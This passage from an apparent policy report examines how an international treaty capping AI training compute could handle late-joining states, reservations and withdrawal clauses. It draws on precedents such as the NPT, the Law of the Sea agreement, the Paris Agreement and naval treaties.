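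| Conditions set by a council (Sugar Agreement) | The council | Different for each newcomer | The council's members control entry |

An AI treaty could also include Taiwan by borrowing from WTO rules, which let any "separate customs territory" that controls its own trade relations join. Taiwan joined the WTO under that description in January 2002, three weeks after China. The treaty could define a similar category for territories that control their own chip exports, though China would have to agree, as it did at the WTO.

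### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is open to all states, but it divides them permanently into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done. Every other state must join without nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

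The cutoff date was already eighteen months past when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could rush to test a bomb before it. For the same reason, France and China lost no status by waiting. When they acceded in 1992, they received the same position as the three founding nuclear powers. Both carried out further nuclear tests before stopping in 1996.

South Africa had to give up more, because it had already built six nuclear weapons. It dismantled them and acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear state, but disclosed the programme only in March 1993. Inspectors then had to check the programme's history, partly by comparing production records with the remaining uranium, and South Africa's cooperation made this possible. Its leaders also had less use for the weapons by the time they gave them up, because the Cold War was ending and the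 government wanted to end its isolation.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined as non-nuclear states, between 1993 and 1994, and sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Ukraine received security assurances from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom. Russia then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, which made Ukraine's case a discouraging example for any state considering giving up a strategic asset in return for promises.

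India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, while Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. All three could accede, but only if they disarmed first. After the 1998 tests, the UN Security Council urged India and Pakistan to join and reminded them that they could not have the status of nuclear-weapon states. India has long called the treaty discriminatory because China's weapons are legitimate under it and India's are not.

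The cut-off probably discouraged some states from building weapons, since a later test could not earn them recognition. But states could still benefit from holding out. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporters of nuclear technology, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with states that do not accept full inspections. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and kept its weapons. It gained one of the treaty's main benefits without joining, which may have encouraged other holdouts to expect similar treatment.

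### Reservations

A newcomer that dislikes one part of a treaty may try to join with a reservation. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or allows only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, but under Article 20 a state that has not done so within twelve months normally counts as having accepted the reservation. An objection does not prevent the treaty from applying between the objecting state and the newcomer unless the objecting state says it does.

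If a state uses a reservation to exclude a provision, Article 21 also releases the other parties from that provision in their dealings with that state. The state can withdraw its reservation at any time (Article 22). A reservation must be in writing, and a state that made one at signature must confirm it when it ratifies (Article 23).

This reciprocity gives little protection under a cap on AI training. If a newcomer reserved the right to train models at ten times the limit, the other parties would no longer owe that state the stricter limit, but they would still owe it to one another. They would have to keep restraining their own developers while the newcomer's developers trained above the limit. A reservation against inspections would cause similar trouble, because no party could be confident that the others were obeying the cap if one large data centre stayed closed to inspectors.

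Restrictive agreements often ban reservations. The Montreal Protocol does, as does the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some governments try to avoid a ban by calling their reservation a declaration. The UN Secretary-General judges the statement by its effect and refuses the whole accession if it clearly excludes an obligation. If the effect is unclear, the Secretary-General may ask the state to explain, and accepts the accession if the state confirms that the statement is not a reservation.

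The MIRI draft has no clause on reservations. Because the draft would set up an organisation, Article 20 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would probably require the organisation's competent body, presumably the Executive Council, to accept each reservation. Smaller parties would have no individual right to refuse a reservation that the United States and China had accepted.

A complete ban on reservations can keep out a state that objects to a single clause. The Rome Statute prohibits reservations but originally allowed a new party to exclude war crimes by its nationals or on its territory from the Court's jurisdiction for seven years. France and Colombia used this option. The MIRI draft instead allows more automated monitoring and less physical access by foreign inspectors at data centres that are sensitive for national security. Any party can ask for this treatment, so a newcomer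 with a military cluster might not need a reservation.

### Seabed rules rewritten for holdouts

Founders can also change the treaty itself to attract states that stayed out. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, placed deep-seabed mining under an international authority. It required mining companies to share technology, limited production and gave the authority its own mining enterprise, which richer states would help finance. The United States voted against the Convention because of these rules, and other industrial countries refused to sign or delayed ratification. Developing countries supplied nearly all of the first 60 ratifications, enough to bring the Convention into force in November 1994, but few of them had the money or technology to mine the seabed.

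After four years of consultations, the UN General Assembly adopted a second agreement in July 1994 by 121 votes to none. It removed the compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and the duty to finance the enterprise. It also let small groups of states with common interests block decisions in the authority's council. It reserved one council seat for the state with the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, which was the United States.

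The agreement avoided the Convention's slow amendment procedure. Its text would prevail over the Convention's wherever the two conflicted, and any state that joined the Convention from then on would accept both. States that had supported the agreement in the General Assembly would apply it provisionally from November 1994 unless they opted out, so the holdouts could take part under the new rules before their parliaments had voted.

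Germany acceded in October 1994, and Japan, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had all joined by 1997. The United States signed the new agreement but has never joined, and its provisional membership of the authority ended in 1998. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, the minimum needed to defeat the treaty. Türkiye and Venezuela also stayed out, mainly over maritime boundaries, which the 1994 changes did not address.

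The concessions satisfied the executive branch of the American government, but not enough senators. The United States can still take up its reserved seat whenever it joins, and in the meantime it remains free to act outside the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters. Founders of an AI treaty who rewrite it for a holdout could make the concessions expire if the state has not joined by a certain date, or withhold them until its legislature has approved the new terms.

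### A state that joins an AI cap three years late

Suppose the MIRI draft takes effect on 1 January 2028, and a state that had stayed out accedes on 1 January 2031. It has chips equivalent to 40,000 Nvidia H100s in two large data centres, and a few hundred more in universities. In December 2030, one of its companies used the data centres to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap.

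If training had kept becoming three times more efficient each year despite the treaty's limits on research, the model could match one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP using the methods available at the start of 2028. It might be better than the models that members trained before the cap and still use. The accession terms have to settle four matters.

| Matter | Generous terms | Harsh terms | Possible compromise |
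|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Declare them within two years, with no questions about their origin | Surrender all chips acquired since 2028 | Keep declared chips under monitoring; lose any that inspectors find later |
| Model | Use and improve it freely | Delete it | Use it only in monitored data centres, with no further training |
| Transition | Three years to comply with everything | None | Cap applies on the first day; later deadlines for small clusters |
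| Decisions | Immediate seat with a veto | No seat | A vote on some matters after several years of clean inspections |

**Chips.** The draft would let the newcomer keep its chips but require it to place clusters above the size limit in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues want founders to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. The newcomer could follow the same timetable, in which case inspectors would enter its two large data centres on the day it joined.

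A late joiner's declaration would be harder to check than a founder's. Members would have refused to sell the state chips since 2028, so any it had acquired since then would have come from its own factories, other outsiders or smugglers. Inspectors would need a history of purchases as well as a list of machines. Chemical weapons inspectors face a similar problem with old transfers. OPCW's *A. Declarations* requires a state with incomplete records for 1946 to 1970 to declare what it knows and explain the gaps.

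Syria's experience suggests that a coalition should not treat a late joiner's first declaration as final. Seven years after Syria became a full party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors still found "gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies" in a declaration it had amended many times, according to Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes dilemma* (2020). A 90-day deadline to resolve them had just expired. An AI coalition could keep more influence over a newcomer by allowing chip sales to it only after inspectors had accepted its declaration.

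On a literal reading, the draft lets the state keep its model, because the cap prohibits training and the run ended before the treaty applied. The company could also train the model further, up to the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models, but would need approval for anything above 10^22 FLOP. If the run had still been under way on 1 January, the state would have had to stop it, but the company could have kept the partly trained model.

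The accession terms would therefore have to restrict the model explicitly. Deletion would be almost impossible to verify, because a copy fits on a few hard drives, and it would be pointless if the company had already published the model. Inspectors could more easily confirm that nobody was training the model further in the large data centres. The technical body should also test what the model can do, but the terms would have to provide for this, because the tests in the draft are for models that developers trained within its limits.

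**Transition.** The treaty's duties can start at different times. A ban on new large runs can apply immediately, but a state needs time to move small university clusters into monitored buildings. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that joins after the ten-year period for destroying weapons must destroy its own as soon as possible, on a schedule the Executive Council approves. Iraq joined under this rule in 2009, so it was not in breach of deadlines that had already passed. The NPT gives a new non-nuclear member 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring its inspection agreement into force. A state with 40,000 chips would need interim inspections during any such delay.

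A state that joins late will want some say over when the cap ends. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would define the conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions might already be written when a state joins in the third year. The council could offer that state a vote on relaxing the cap but no veto over inspections, and write the vote into the accession terms, as the Sugar Agreement's council does.

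### Rewarding a race or freezing an order

Outsiders that expect to keep whatever they build before joining have a reason to build first. For example, a state can pay 6 to train a prohibited model that gives it an advantage worth 2 a year for five years. It could join two years after finishing the model, and membership would be worth 1.5 a year for the remaining three years.

| Choice | If newcomers may keep such models | If newcomers must give them up |
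|---|---|---|
| Join without training the model | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Train the model, then join | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Train the model and stay out | 4 | 4 |

The state does best to race first and join later under the generous rule, but to join without racing, as the founders want, under the harsh one.

The harsh rule becomes harder to defend once a state has trained the model anyway. Its 6 is gone, and over the remaining three years it would gain 6 by staying out with the model but only 4.5 by giving it up and joining. The members would be tempted to let it keep the model, because they would rather have its data centres under inspection. Outsiders that foresee this will race despite the rule. Members are less likely to make an exception if the rule is written into the treaty, where only an amendment can change it. The NPT's cut-off date has never changed, although India's trade exemption shows that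 members can soften the consequences in other ways.

Strict terms can also put the newcomer at a permanent disadvantage to the founders. In the example, members would still be using their pre-2028 models, some trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A newcomer that had to delete a model of similar ability would have the same complaint that India has about the NPT. It would also have broken no rule by training the model, since the cap did not bind it at the time. A government could reasonably refuse to join on those terms, and its data centres would then remain outside the inspection system.

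One compromise would let a newcomer run its model only if it is no more capable than the best model that members still run. If tests showed that it was more capable, its developer would have to keep it switched off under seal. The state would gain no lasting lead by racing, but would not have to accept a lower position than members either. The compromise depends on tests that can compare models reliably, which evaluators cannot yet promise. It would also still reward an outsider for catching up with the members.

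The founders could reduce that reward by limiting the allowance to models finished before a cut-off date. The date should already have passed when they announce it, as the NPT's had, because a future date would encourage outsiders to race to finish models before it. A state that trained a prohibited model after the date could still join and keep its chips under monitoring, but it would have to seal the model. Some states would stay out for that reason. The founders would have to judge whether losing them was worse than encouraging others to race, which would depend on how dangerous the next large training run was likely to be.

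## Withdrawal clauses and their effect on joining

A government deciding whether to accept a cap on AI training will want to know how it could leave. If a state outside the agreement catches up or inspections fail, a member that can withdraw loses less than one that cannot. A withdrawal clause may therefore bring in a state that would refuse a permanent commitment. But every party gets the same right, so each also has to consider that a rival might leave to get ahead.

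Most exit clauses require notice, a period between announcing withdrawal and being free of the treaty. A longer notice period keeps a state bound for longer if an outsider catches up, but gives it more warning if a rival leaves the treaty to race.

| Exit rule | Payoff if an outsider catches up | Payoff if a rival leaves to race | Expected value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | −20 | Does not arise | −0.8 |
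| Immediate exit | −2 | −24 | −1.4 |
| Short notice | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |
| Long notice | −15 | −2 | −0.7 |

With these invented figures, the state joins only if the notice period is short. If it feared its rival more, with chances of 5% for the outsider and 30% for the rival, long notice would be worth more (1.25) than short notice (0.55).

Easy exit also affects what states are willing to agree to. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, states start with less cooperation because one of them might leave. Under an AI cap, a government that expected its rival to leave might keep a large training run ready to start. Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that before joining, a state that expects to grow stronger will want easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. If China expected to overtake the United States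 in AI, it would have reason to ask for both.

### Leaving without an exit clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that a state cannot leave without the other parties' consent. To overcome that presumption, the state has to show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice.

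Lawyers disagreed about which treaties imply a right to leave. Helfer (2012) recounts in *Terminating Treaties* that Humphrey Waldock, who prepared drafts for the International Law Commission, thought states could leave trade treaties and alliances, but that disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely. The Commission did not adopt his classification, but it suggests that a state would struggle to leave an AI cap that had no exit clause. North Korea had a similar problem in 1997, when it tried to leave a UN human rights covenant. The UN Secretary-General considered that it needed every other party's consent, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the covenant.

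Article 60 covers serious breaches. If one party violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the others can unanimously suspend or end the treaty. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule the Commission designed with disarmament in mind. China could probably rely on this rule if the United States secretly trained a model far above the cap, but no party could use it against a state that never joined the treaty.

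Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks this might apply if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. But negotiators already foresee this danger, and a treaty that mentioned it would prove that they had. The International Court of Justice also interprets the rule narrowly, and in 1997 rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a dam treaty with Slovakia.

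States therefore have good reason to write their own exit clause. Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state has to explain those events, but Helfer notes that such clauses generally let the state itself judge whether they meet that test. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not block it.

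A departing state must comply with the treaty until the notice period ends, and it remains responsible for any breaches it committed before leaving. It can cancel its notice at any time before that period ends.

### What studies of exit clauses have found

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, most of them between two states. Helfer reports that 60% had an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Koremenos and Nau also compared notice periods in 86 agreements and found that longer notice was more common where states had an incentive to break their promises while others kept theirs, a situation political scientists call an enforcement problem.

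An AI cap would have a severe enforcement problem, so the finding suggests a long notice period for withdrawal. But the study covered how governments design treaties, not whether the design persuades states to join. Governments might choose long notice periods because they attract members, or because states that are already committed want protection from one another.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) tested the effect on joining more directly, using 619 environmental agreements. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign an agreement were more than ten times higher if the agreement required over twelve months' notice of withdrawal than if it required exactly twelve. If it required less than twelve months, the odds were about a sixth of those for exactly twelve. One would expect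 the opposite if states mainly wanted to be able to leave easily.

The evidence for very long notice periods is weak, however. Only about 2% of the agreements required more than twelve months' notice, and between 1994 and 2004 states were less likely to sign such agreements. Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred exit clauses like those they had accepted before. For an AI cap, the familiar model would probably be the arms control clause, which usually requires three to six months' notice.

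States seldom leave treaties. Helfer cites a count of 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements. Leaving can damage a state's relations with the remaining members. Schmidt, a political scientist, found that those members ratify fewer agreements with the departing state afterwards. A government that believed it was close to decisive AI capabilities might accept that damage.

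### Two exit clauses for an AI cap

The MIRI draft and Finke's proposal both use the "extraordinary events" formula, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | MIRI draft (2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips before exit | Large clusters removed or permanently disabled | No special rule |
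| After exit | Other parties may still use force to stop work on superintelligence | Not specified |
| If no outsider could catch up | Exit clause stays | No exit clause |

During its year of notice, a state leaving the MIRI agreement would have to help inspectors confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI. It would have to either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council controls or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond those they found in past treaties. They want barriers to withdrawal because one country's departure could lead others to follow and restart the AI race.

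These conditions would protect the remaining members if the departing state complied. But a state that left because an outsider was catching up would give up the chips it needed to respond. It would be worse off than a state that had never joined, which could keep its chips. That is a strong reason for the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, not to join.

Compliance would be hard to enforce, because a government that thought its supreme interests were in danger might give notice of withdrawal and then refuse to dismantle anything. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that need regular approval from several parties to keep working. These would not depend on the departing state's cooperation, but each government would have to give a rival control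 over its infrastructure from the start.

### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke wants members to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of a non-signatory that has enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre to house them. He assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The four-month notice period matches the shortest time anyone has taken to build such a data centre so far. If the non-signatory needed the twelve months planned for a gigawatt-scale site, members would have time to spare.

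The table counts months from the start of construction and assumes that a member gives notice as soon as it discovers the site.

| Notice and discovery | Member is free to exceed the cap | If the site takes 4 months | If the site takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, discovered at once | Month 4 | On time | 8 months early |
| 4 months, discovered after 2 months | Month 6 | 2 months late | 6 months early |
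| 12 months, discovered at once | Month 12 | 8 months late | On time |
| 12 months, discovered after 2 months | Month 14 | 10 months late | 2 months late |

The result depends heavily on when the member discovers the site. Finke assumes that signatories have no reliable way to prevent or predict an outsider's expansion. If they tracked chip sales well enough to spot the outsider's purchases six months before construction began, even a ten-month notice period would be short enough.

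How long notice should last also depends on the size of the cap. A month-long training run at the MIRI draft's limit would need about 390 chips, which an existing data centre could probably house within weeks. By Finke's reasoning, notice under that cap should therefore last weeks, not months. But an outsider that reached the limit would only match what members were allowed to train, and many members would still have larger models from before the cap. It would be more useful to base the notice period on how long the outsider would need to build a model that could overtake those of the members.

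Finke's calculation concerns outsiders, whereas Koremenos and Nau's finding concerns members that leave to gain an advantage. A departing member that already has large data centres could start training on the day its notice expired. If its rival gave notice the next day, it could start training just one day later. Four months' notice might therefore be enough to prevent a surprise, but it leaves little time to negotiate and save the treaty. It is also fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's 86 agreements.

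Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. The naval treaty bound its members until at least the end of 1936, and a state had to give two years' notice to leave. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed on the earliest possible date.

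That precedent supports a temporary ban on leaving more than a permanent one, and Finke's five-year limit is consistent with it. But governments may want to leave for other reasons, for example if they come to think AI is less dangerous than they had believed. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above verifiability for this reason, and acknowledges that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to violate the agreement. The US Senate could find it hard to accept five years without a right to withdraw.

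### North Korea's disputed exit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state that withdraws to give three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that only one day of the original notice remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

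Many parties did not accept this. They could argue that North Korea had cancelled its first notice and had to start again, or that the events it cited did not justify leaving. If the withdrawal was invalid, North Korea remained bound and its later nuclear weapons work, including its first test in October 2006, was a breach. If it was valid, the treaty stopped applying to North Korea, although Security Council sanctions still bound it as a UN member. The NPT's parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

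The drafters of an AI treaty could easily prevent the argument about the remaining day by requiring a state that cancels its notice of withdrawal to begin a full new notice period if it later decides to leave. They could also require an emergency meeting and extra inspections as soon as any state gives notice. Neither rule would stop a determined government, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not persuade North Korea to give up its weapons.

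### The United States and the Paris Agreement

A party to the Paris Agreement could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, and then had to wait another year to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but the earliest possible exit was 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. President Biden submitted an instrument to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

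The Paris Agreement's three-year waiting period kept the United States in for nearly all of Trump's first term. With only four months' notice and no waiting period, it could have left by October 2017. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports Koremenos's finding that waiting periods tend to be longer where governments have trouble committing themselves to a policy over time. A waiting period in an agreement to cap AI could likewise stop a new president from leaving at once, but it would also keep members bound if a state outside it advanced quickly.

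A temporary withdrawal could also matter more under an AI treaty than under a climate treaty. The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for 107 days the first time it left, which made little difference to the climate. In a similar period outside an AI cap, a company could train a prohibited model and still have it when its country rejoined. The treaty should therefore apply its rules for late joiners to returning members, including any cut-off date for models they may keep.

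### Who can take the United States out

The US Constitution does not specify who can withdraw from a treaty, but in modern practice the president decides. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who held the power. Later presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles without a vote in Congress.

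Congress has tried to limit this power with a law, passed in December 2023, that forbids the president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on it. Congress could put a similar rule in the law that implements an AI cap, but other governments could not be sure that a president would obey it.

A US president can end an international obligation more easily than a domestic law. If Congress passed a statute banning large training runs, the ban would normally continue after the US withdrew from the treaty until Congress repealed it, unless the statute tied the ban to the treaty. China might therefore find an American commitment more credible if it were backed by a statute that did not expire automatically, even though a president could still enforce the statute weakly.

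Courts in other countries have sometimes stopped a withdrawal. In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court, and the government cancelled its notice the next month.

### Suspending the cap if an outsider advances

A treaty could also suspend its limits if a named non-party passed a set capability, so that members could respond without leaving. The treaty would remain in force and inspections would continue. The United States and China would be released from the limits at the same time, so neither would have to wonder whether the other had started first. With this protection, a state that feared being overtaken might accept a longer notice period for withdrawal. Peacock and colleagues found some support for this kind of flexibility. The odds of signing an agreement roughly doubled with each point on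 a three-point scale of flexibility within the treaty, a measure that included exceptions to particular provisions.

Naval arms control provides a precedent. The United States, Britain and France limited battleships to 35,000 tons in a 1936 treaty that Japan refused to join. The treaty let its members exceed the limit if an outsider built larger ships. In early 1938 the members asked Japan for an assurance that it was not doing so. Japan refused, and they invoked the clause and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons that June. Japan was building battleships of more than 60,000 tons, larger than the members had suspected.

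A member that wanted to resume training could abuse the clause by selling the outsider chips, or by allowing a company to publish a powerful model that the outsider could then improve until it passed the threshold. It could also exaggerate the outsider's progress. The outsider would gain bargaining power, because it could threaten to end everyone else's restraint. Naming only one state in the clause would encourage developers to move to another.

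A more basic objection is that suspension would restart the race when the danger was greatest. If an outsider came close to superintelligence, releasing the two leading AI powers from the cap would add two more projects that might lose control. The drafters could reduce this risk by raising the cap only to the outsider's level, as the naval powers tried to do, and for no more than 90 days at a time. They could also set an absolute limit that no suspension could lift, so members would have to respond to a project near superintelligence by other means.

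Verification would be easiest if the outsider released its model. Inspectors could then test it, either online or by downloading it, with questions they had kept secret so that the developer could not train it on the answers. Showing that a model can do something is easier than proving that it cannot, so a capability trigger is more workable than a safety certificate. For a secret model, members would have to rely on satellite images, electricity use, chip purchases, intelligence and whistleblowers. They might find a large data centre this way without learning what the model inside it could do. The MIRI draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-parties but does not oblige them to.

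The parties also have to agree on who decides when the evidence is sufficient to suspend the cap. If the United States and China both had to agree, either could keep the other bound while the outsider advanced. If either could decide alone, it could use the clause to leave quickly without notice. It would be better for the treaty's technical body to run tests agreed in advance, with the suspension starting automatically after a positive result unless both powers voted to stop it. For a secret project, evidence of a large new data centre could first trigger a demand for inspection and allow members to prepare. A refusal would count against the outsider, as Japan's did in 1938, but would not alone be enough to lift the cap.
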